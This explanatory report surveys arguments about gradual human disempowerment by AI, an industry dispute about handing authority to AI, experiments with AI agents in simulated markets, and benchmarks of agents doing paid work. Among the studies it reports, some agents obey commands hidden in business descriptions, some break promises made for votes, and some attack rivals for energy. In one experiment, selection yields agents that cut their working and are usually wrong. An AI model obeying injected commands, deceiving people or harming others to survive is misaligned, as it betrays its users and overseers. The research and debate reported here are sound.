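Here w₁ and L₁ are the wage and amount of human labour, and w₂ and L₂ are the same for AI labour. If agents do 80% of the work and earn the same wage as people, P is 20%. If the human wage then falls to half the agents' wage, P drops to about 11%. The model assumes that human wages decline exponentially as AI labour grows, so the loss of power is built in. It also leaves out votes and anything people receive as owners, although the pay for an agent's work goes to whoever owns the agent.

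Passive shareholders receive profits without contributing labour or expertise. An investor in an index fund, which holds a small stake in every large listed company, collects her part of the profits without knowing what most of the companies do. Courts, auditors and the freedom to sell protect her. Defenders of human ownership expect this arrangement to carry over to an economy run by AI agents, with everyone owning a stake and receiving profits regardless of who manages the companies.

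The comparison supports the claim about income, but it also shows that income can come with little influence. The fund's managers usually cast the votes attached to her shares. She could not run the companies herself, so she relies on directors, analysts and regulators to judge whether executives are cheating her. If agents took over those jobs too, she would depend on agents to check other agents.

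Owners can also keep their property but hold a shrinking share of total wealth if the economy grows mostly in other areas. Britain's great landowners dominated both wealth and Parliament in the early nineteenth century. Nobody seized their land, but industry grew much larger than farming, cheap imported grain pushed down rents from the 1870s, and many families sold their estates after the First World War. An index fund protects against this only if the new wealth appears in companies that the fund can buy. Critics of the ownership argument doubt that an index fund could capture enough of the new wealth if agents were changing the economy very fast, especially if the most valuable firms stayed private or belonged to no person.

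People who own almost nothing would depend on the state for a share of the proceeds, and so on votes and laws.

### Do votes and laws depend on being useful?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation to make AI agents answerable for harm, argues that the remedies for gradual disempowerment are political. It argues that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This reply relies on the fact that political and legal rights don't depend on employment. A retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and people can sue whether or not they have a job.

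Votes and laws depend on people to carry them out. When a government loses an election, officials, police and soldiers start to take orders from its successor, and their willingness to do so protects the result better than any legal text. If agents held those posts, elections would bind the government only to the extent that the agents put the law above the instructions they were given. Agents built to follow the law might enforce an election result more reliably than officials whom a president can bribe or frighten, but agents built to obey whoever holds office would remove the check that stopped the Moscow coup, which was people's ability to refuse orders.

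Voting may also give people less influence today than those who raise this objection suppose. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with opinion surveys. Once they accounted for what the wealthy and organised interest groups wanted, the wishes of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics have pointed out that average and wealthy Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. The finding is awkward for both sides, because it shows that neither the right to vote nor being needed guarantees influence. American employers and governments depended heavily on ordinary people's work in those years.

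*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules for AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. By this test, a country that hands many decisions to agents has not permanently disempowered its citizens if they can still reverse the arrangement. The grocery owner in the earlier example has the right to dismiss her agent but cannot realistically use it, because doing so would ruin her business. A country could end up in the same position if agents ran its tax office or power grid.

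### Could loyal agents make people stronger?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people as a whole could lose their influence even if AI agents do what their principals want. Critics have attacked this part of the argument most. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on AI safety forums, objects that the paper treats every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. The essay argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that an AI that shared their goals could pursue those goals better, and that refusing to hand over control might therefore be a grave mistake.

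Others in the debate imagine each person having an agent to represent her. Today a tenant who disputes a rent increase faces a landlord with a lawyer. With a capable agent, she could find the relevant rule, file the complaint and join other tenants in an afternoon. Her agent could also warn her when an arrangement threatened her long-term interests. Critics doubt that people with such an adviser would gradually lose power, unless they never asked for its advice or ignored it.

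Defenders of the argument reply that good advice doesn't remove competition. Suppose the grocery owner's agent is entirely loyal. It tells her it could build a successor good enough to undercut the chain down the road, but it is only 90% sure the successor would be loyal too. She would rather not take the risk, but if her competitors take it, she has to follow them or close. The owners can then end up with an outcome none of them wanted, even though each has a loyal adviser. Some critics accept that coordination problems are an exception to their case.

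People would also be unequally represented. A corporate landlord that spends a thousand times as much on agents as a tenant can have them search longer, file more and negotiate with everyone at once. Agents would leave the tenant better off than she is now without a lawyer, but the landlord would have better agents than hers.

In the forum discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one participant argues that existing plans for making AI safe are necessary but would not stop gradual disempowerment even if they succeeded completely. Another replies that corrigibility would stop it. A corrigible agent, in this sense, behaves as part of its user and leaves her able to understand and correct it, much as an artificial leg lets someone walk by herself instead of being carried. This would solve the problem of the owner who no longer understands her own shop, but it would not stop her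 competitors from choosing a faster agent that explained less. Researchers also do not yet know how to build corrigible agents reliably.

### Would people resist, and would it work?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one system to cause losses in the others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this into a causal chain in which institutions delegate more to AI because people are slower, people lose the skills they no longer practise, and eventually they cannot take the work back even if they want to.

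The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people also notice what is happening to them, form opinions about it and organise. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023, demanding rules on AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. In his view, the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off major conflict before such AI exists.

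He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong labour protection and stricter AI laws, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States mostly leaves companies to manage risks voluntarily. He therefore expects countries to take different paths, and some may reverse course.

These objections weaken the claim that decline is the natural course of events, but they do less against the underlying argument, because most of the resistance Jedlička describes works only when the other side needs the people resisting. Screenwriters could win concessions by striking because studios needed their scripts. The Luddites had a weaker position, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. If studios could produce films that audiences wanted without any writers, a strike would give writers no leverage.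 People would then have to rely on votes, boycotts or force, and Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-assisted security apparatus to contain a revolt. Jedlička criticises them for treating that possibility only briefly. To work, resistance will probably have to come while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that timing is less of a concern, because a slow loss of influence gives people a chance to see problems and respond, while an AI takeover or a coup carried out with AI might become visible only when it was too late to stop. The essay guesses, without data, that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The comparison with concentrated power is still useful, because a few people who owned most of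 the agents could keep all their influence while everyone else lost theirs. Much of the evidence from oil states fits that outcome better than it fits a world in which nobody is in charge.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

Until recently this debate took place mostly among researchers. In his October lecture, Ball described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will come to direct companies and governments. He stressed that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they welcome it. OpenAI published his text as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on 18 November, noting that the views were his own. A week earlier, the writer Ruxandra Teslo had reported in *Handing over humanity* (2026) a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who said he expected a benevolent AI to rule over people. He would have preferred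 a different outcome, but he feared extinction more.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, similar to the case for self-driving cars, is that once AI can demonstrably prevent deaths better than any person, refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical.

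Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

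Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

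Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei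 had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The two sides had commercial reasons to stress their differences. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before, and it competes with Meta and OpenAI. Both sides held that people should stay in charge of government. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, which completes a journey that its passenger chose. It is less clear for an agent whose task is to run a benefits office, because deciding individual claims is also governing. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is about these cases, in which people hand over one task after another without ever voting to hand over the state.

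Amodei said companies might have to slow or stop deployment in some circumstances, including severe disruption to jobs and the use of AI to develop its own successors without enough human supervision. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions without the public. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

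## Experiments in which AI agents trade and compete in markets

Whether people keep their influence depends partly on how AI agents behave when they buy, sell and look for work, and researchers have built small markets to find out. One prediction behind these experiments comes from *The Coasean Singularity?*, in which Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to do the work of using a market very cheaply. This work includes learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent can ask fifty suppliers for a quote almost as easily as one, and it can start haggling over a holiday rental eighteen months ahead because its time costs so little. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the cost of using a market explains much about how firms are organised.

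AI agents could strengthen people's position in markets by making it easier to bargain. Phone companies profit when customers choose contracts that don't fit how they use their phones, and an agent that read every tariff could prevent this. A family that buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who sell houses every week, and an agent that had learned from millions of sales would make the two sides more equal.

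Using AI agents could also take people out of market decisions. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use an agent either because it decides better than they would, or because it saves them a lot of effort while deciding about as well or even somewhat worse. In the second case, people accept less control over the outcome. The effects also depend on who supplies the agent. A customer can bring her own or use one supplied by the platform where she shops, which Shahidi and colleagues call a "bowling-shoe" agent. The platform's agent has detailed information about the platform but may steer her towards what the platform wants to sell. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would gain overall, since agents can also flood employers with applications and push firms to hide their prices better.

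### Agents that haggled for Anthropic's staff

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had AI agents sell their unwanted belongings and buy things from their colleagues. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging service, and nobody could step in once trading began.

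Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, the deals were real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the participants then met to hand over the goods.

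People with the stronger model, Opus, did better. In the mixed markets, they completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, Opus earned sellers an extra $2.68 per item and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are large, since the median item cost $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

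The people with Haiku mostly failed to notice their losses. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. They chose after seeing the results of all four markets, whereas in an ordinary market the bicycle's owner would see only the $38. A survey of 28 people could miss a modest preference, so the finding is better evidence that people easily overlook such losses than that they never notice them.

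Instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave the same instruction paid no less than others. The agents did act on people's choices of goods and prices, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. But a better model helped people more than better instructions did, and Anthropic had decided which model each person got.

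The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to have the company's agents trade for them with colleagues. Their enthusiasm, including the 46% who said they would pay for such a service, is therefore weak evidence about the public. The price gap is stronger evidence, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same people and items across markets. The gap could be wider or narrower where strangers trade for larger sums, or where companies build agents to take advantage of weaker ones.

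### More choice, and sellers who respond

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger market with no people in it. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, created 100 agents for invented customers and 300 for invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. Her agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The researchers measured the value customers got minus what they paid.

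Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when given the three best matches. The agents did worse with an ordinary text search, though the leading models still beat a simple rule that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses however many they were shown, although Shahidi and colleagues had predicted that agents would search exhaustively where people only sample. Agents also chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking well, so customers'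 preferences would have less effect on which restaurants succeed.

Some agents were also easy to cheat. Bansal and colleagues had businesses invent awards or hide commands in their descriptions, and GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. These models are more than a year old, and the large differences between them suggest that developers can reduce these weaknesses. Still, Bansal and colleagues favour agents that help people with important purchases over agents that replace people.

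Better market rules could also help. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that current technical standards cover how an agent reaches a service, pays for it and proves its identity, but not how to decide who gets something that many agents want. A market that collected all the offers before any agent could accept one would remove the reward for being first.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which sellers learned from what happened. The six sellers, run by language models, earned part of their income from fees, including up to $12 for an extra that renters had to cancel online before a deadline. Half of the 200 simulated renters then received an AI assistant. While the sellers' terms stayed fixed, an assistant saved its user $13.70 a day. Once the sellers could respond, they raised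 their daily rates and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $5 came from lower rental bills. The rest came from avoiding taxi fares, which some renters without an assistant had to pay because they never finished booking a car.

Huang and Xiao also compared an assistant that had permission to cancel the extra with one that could only advise and send reminders. The extra was cancelled in time on 36% of rentals without an assistant, 97% with the first kind and 93% with the second, so renters could get nearly all of the gain while keeping the final step for themselves. Real people might benefit less from advice. The simulated renters read the small print on more than 80% of days and usually followed a plan they had approved, whereas field studies have found that at most 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement.

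### Agents that compete for jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated an online platform for short jobs on which every worker was an agent. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or trained in one type of task. No one, including the agent itself, could see an agent's true skill, but everyone could see its reputation, which depended on the quality of its past work. The platform chose workers by reputation and price, with slightly more weight on reputation.

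Eight language models competed for 100 rounds against two simple programs that followed fixed rules. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15%, mainly by bidding low, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 took 14%, and the two programs took 7% and 5%. Only one language model, Llama 4 Maverick, did worse than the programs, apparently because it failed to bid and train consistently from round to round.

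Chiu and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most successful ones judged their own chances realistically, worked out what their rivals were doing, and planned several rounds ahead. To test whether these habits caused the success, they instructed some GPT-5 agents to reason this way and had them compete with GPT-5 agents given one of two standard prompts. The instructed agents took 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for the agents with standard prompts. They also used simulated recessions to prepare for better conditions, training in 25% of rounds, up from 9% in normal conditions.

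The simulation also produced signs of concentration. A human freelancer can do only so much at once, but an agent with a good reputation can take every job it wins if its operator runs enough instances. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all workers get equal shares and approaches 1 when one worker gets everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill, but 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of job, because workers could then build a reputation in a niche. The 100 workers in this part of the study chose at random, so the concentration came from the platform's rules rather than the workers' strategies.

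The platform's rules also affected prices. When it published the winning bids, agents undercut one another, and late in the simulation the average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when it did not publish them. The simulated agents had no running costs, which in practice would set a lower limit on bids.

### Selection among copies

The agents on this platform all survived, however badly they did. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) instead removed agents that failed and replaced them with modified copies of those that succeeded. Each market had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In every round, they tried to solve a problem involving multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

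Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One type of market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so they had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Another type charged agents one unit for each token they wrote and nothing for mistakes, so they could avoid losses by averaging no more than 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that agent's instructions with some variation, and started a new agent with the new instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran markets without payments, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each version ten times.

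| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal, no payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge for tokens produced agents that used few tokens and were nearly always wrong. The market did not reward wrong answers, but the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and instructions that suppressed the working saved money. By the last rounds, some agents had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The fines led to instructions to work step by step and check the result. Part of the improvement in accuracy may have come from the rewriting itself, since accuracy also rose when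 agents were removed at random, though not by enough to rule out chance.

No agent planned this. Neither the agents nor the program that rewrote their instructions had access to the payment rule, and the agents kept no memory between rounds and received no feedback on whether they had been right. A company could run the same process by accident if it dropped the agents that cost too much, copied the profitable ones and never checked their work. Quality could then collapse without anyone deciding to lower it.

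The result depends on the missing check, because agents in the token market earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times in ten. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, philosophers who are sceptical of warnings about AI evolution, compare the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose the traits they want. The experiment fits that comparison, but it also shows that selecting for one trait can change another, a danger breeders know well. The risk is greatest for work whose quality is hard to judge, such as advice or research.

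### Scarcity, trade and survival

Pilgrim's agents could not trade or communicate. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, let agents do both to see whether they would form an economy without being told to. They ran 24 separate worlds for 25 days, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out at zero. The only source of new energy was three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Each puzzle was assigned to one agent, which received the energy if it solved the puzzle.

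Agents made 86 energy transfers to one another, including loans, in the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles. They made none in an extra world without puzzles, though they still talked and voted there. Because only one world lacked puzzles, this is weak evidence that productive work started the trade. Some candidates in the main worlds promised work in exchange for votes, and one winner later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Many of the transfers helped agents stay alive. Of the 34 that went to agents without enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave them enough. But the economy was small and shrinking. Agents in the main worlds lasted about 11 days on average, less than the roughly 12 days their starting energy would have covered if they had done nothing.

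Zhang and Shang also compared leaders with and without power. In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half the leader had no powers and a program assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the leader power raised inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned. When the researchers deleted an instruction to survive, agents supported one another about as much as before. When they removed the consequences of running out of energy, transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, though agents still competed for office and promised each other work. In these worlds, consequences shaped behaviour more than the wording of the prompt did. But the researchers had supplied the elections, the office and the means of transfer, so the agents found uses for these institutions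 rather than inventing them.

Wording mattered much more in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). In this experiment, agents moved around a grid, collected energy and died when they ran out. They could also share energy, use 150 units to create offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. With plenty of food, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially.

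In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. Judging by the published percentages, each condition had only six trials, so attacks fell from five to one. In another test, the agents had to cross a poisoned area to fetch treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went in every trial. GPT-4o went in a third of them, though it had always gone when the path was safe.

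Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as a survival instinct that models pick up from human writing. The prompt could explain some of them more simply. In it, the researchers told the agents that they could reproduce and could "attack and kill other agents" for their energy, then asked for their thoughts and feelings. A model trained on many survival stories could continue this one without wanting anything. Agents that avoided the poison may also have concluded that they would die before reaching the treasure. The cause matters less to an operator than the possibility that one sentence in a prompt could change how an agent treats its competitors. The offspring were entries in the researchers' program, so the results are not evidence that agents can set up copies on other computers.

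### From closed markets to open ones

Researchers use closed markets partly for safety. Microsoft said in its *Magentic Marketplace* announcement that questions about fairness, manipulation and consumer welfare "can't be safely answered in production environments" (live markets). A closed market also lets researchers change one rule while keeping everything else the same, as Zhang and Shang did with the leader's powers. Such experiments can show that a rule matters under the chosen conditions, but not how large its effect would be elsewhere.

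Such forecasts can easily fail, and one by Huang and Xiao failed even between two versions of the same simulated rental market, which makes it a poor guide to a real one. Before the main simulation, they built a simpler version in which renters and sellers followed fixed rules based on measurements of the same language models. It predicted that people without an assistant would pay $3.60 more a day as sellers made up for lost fees. When language models played the sellers, the increase was only $0.38, too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the sellers cut fees for everyone.

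Agents also don't reliably behave as people do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an earlier experiment on human volunteers, in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. A larger share of the agents than of the people took part, but the agents' trade was concentrated among fewer sellers. Agent buyers often kept returning even when they would have earned more by staying out. In an open market, an owner who noticed such losses could switch the agent off, and a seller who lost customers could change its offer or leave.

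Apart from the participants in Project Deal, these markets contained no people who could lose work, complain or sue. GPT-5 won its 14% share of the simulated job market from other software, so that share doesn't measure how many human freelancers it could replace. To learn that, researchers have to give agents work that people are paid to do, and let them deal with real customers and pay real bills.

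## Tests and forecasts of agents' ability to do paid work and to copy themselves

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that freelancers have already done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000. On average, a project takes a person about 25 hours and earns $600.

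An agent attempts each project from beginning to end. Human evaluators then compare its result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's result at least as good, so work that falls just short counts as a failure.

When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models may account for only part of this rise, because the Center for AI Safety also used stronger scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) for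 the July results.

Every project in the index is self-contained and produces something an evaluator can inspect. The index therefore leaves out all physical work, as well as remote work that depends on continuing contact with other people, such as tutoring, customer support and project management. It also omits much of what freelancers do around a project, such as finding clients, agreeing on a price and working out what a vague request means.

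An agent that fails most of the time can still take work from people if clients try it first. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an agent's attempt costs $20, and the client spends $50 worth of time judging the result. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, a client who tries it first and hires the freelancer after a failure pays $655 on average, which is more than the freelancer's fee. At a 41.3% success rate, the client pays about $422 on average, and the freelancer loses about two jobs in five. In this example, trying the agent first saves money once its success rate exceeds about 12%, which no agent reached before Fable 5. The client still has to describe the job and accept or reject the result. But a freelancer is hired only for the task, so task displacement is enough to put her out of work.

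The example assumes that the client can recognise good work. The evaluators have a professional's version beside them, which an ordinary client does not.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ranks tasks by the time they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve to its results. In a simple form, the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours is

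p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, and H is the agent's time horizon. Reliability shortens it considerably. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as H.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs, so running for three months does not give an always-on agent a three-month horizon. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

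Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks because METR's older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon kept doubling at this rate, it would pass 160 hours, roughly a working month, about nine months later.

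*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

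Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, so the fast early gains are a poor guide to future progress. Later gains may be a better guide, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

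### Why a long task is not a job

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the people it times are new to the task, so an eight-hour task is one that would take a new hire eight hours. A bookkeeper who has kept the same shop's accounts for years gets more done in a day than a newcomer could. Second, METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields. Third, a program can score most of these tasks, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

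The November update included some of this less tidy work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

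A job also consists of many tasks, and mistakes in one carry over to the next. Six tasks of 27 hours fill a working month. If an agent has an even chance at each and the outcomes are independent, it completes all six about once in 64 tries. People fail too, but an employee often notices, asks someone and repairs the damage before the next task depends on it. A failed test run ends there, but a wrong entry in the shop's books stays, and an agent that relies on its own notes will treat the error as fact the next time it runs. No one knows how long an agent's time horizon would have to be for it to do a whole job. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would correspond to the point at which a leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI.

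Running more copies of an agent speeds up work that divides into separate tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and an operator with a thousand instances can have them all solved within the hour. More instances don't make any one of them better at work that a single instance must carry through from start to finish, such as tracing a fault through a program where each repair exposes another. Having several instances try the same task doesn't always help either. On tasks near its time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so extra attempts can help only with the mixed third. Agents that are easy to copy should therefore displace people first in work that divides into short, independent pieces with easily checked results,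 such as matching invoices to deliveries.

AI companies have started to publish figures for their own research, which is closer to a job than a test is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, agents had taken over some of researchers' tasks but not their whole role, because people at the company still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to release a system.

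Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's later figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the METR trend badly overstates what agents can do at work. By his numbers, OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on real tasks of about 12 minutes. For the same models, he estimates METR horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

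Some of that gap may arise because Naam estimated the METR horizons from an index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements. He also considers the objection that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers gave an agent were impossible, no agent could succeed at 80% of them. But real jobs also include impossible requests, and part of the work is to recognize them and say so.

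### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist in 2027. They mean that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

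In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

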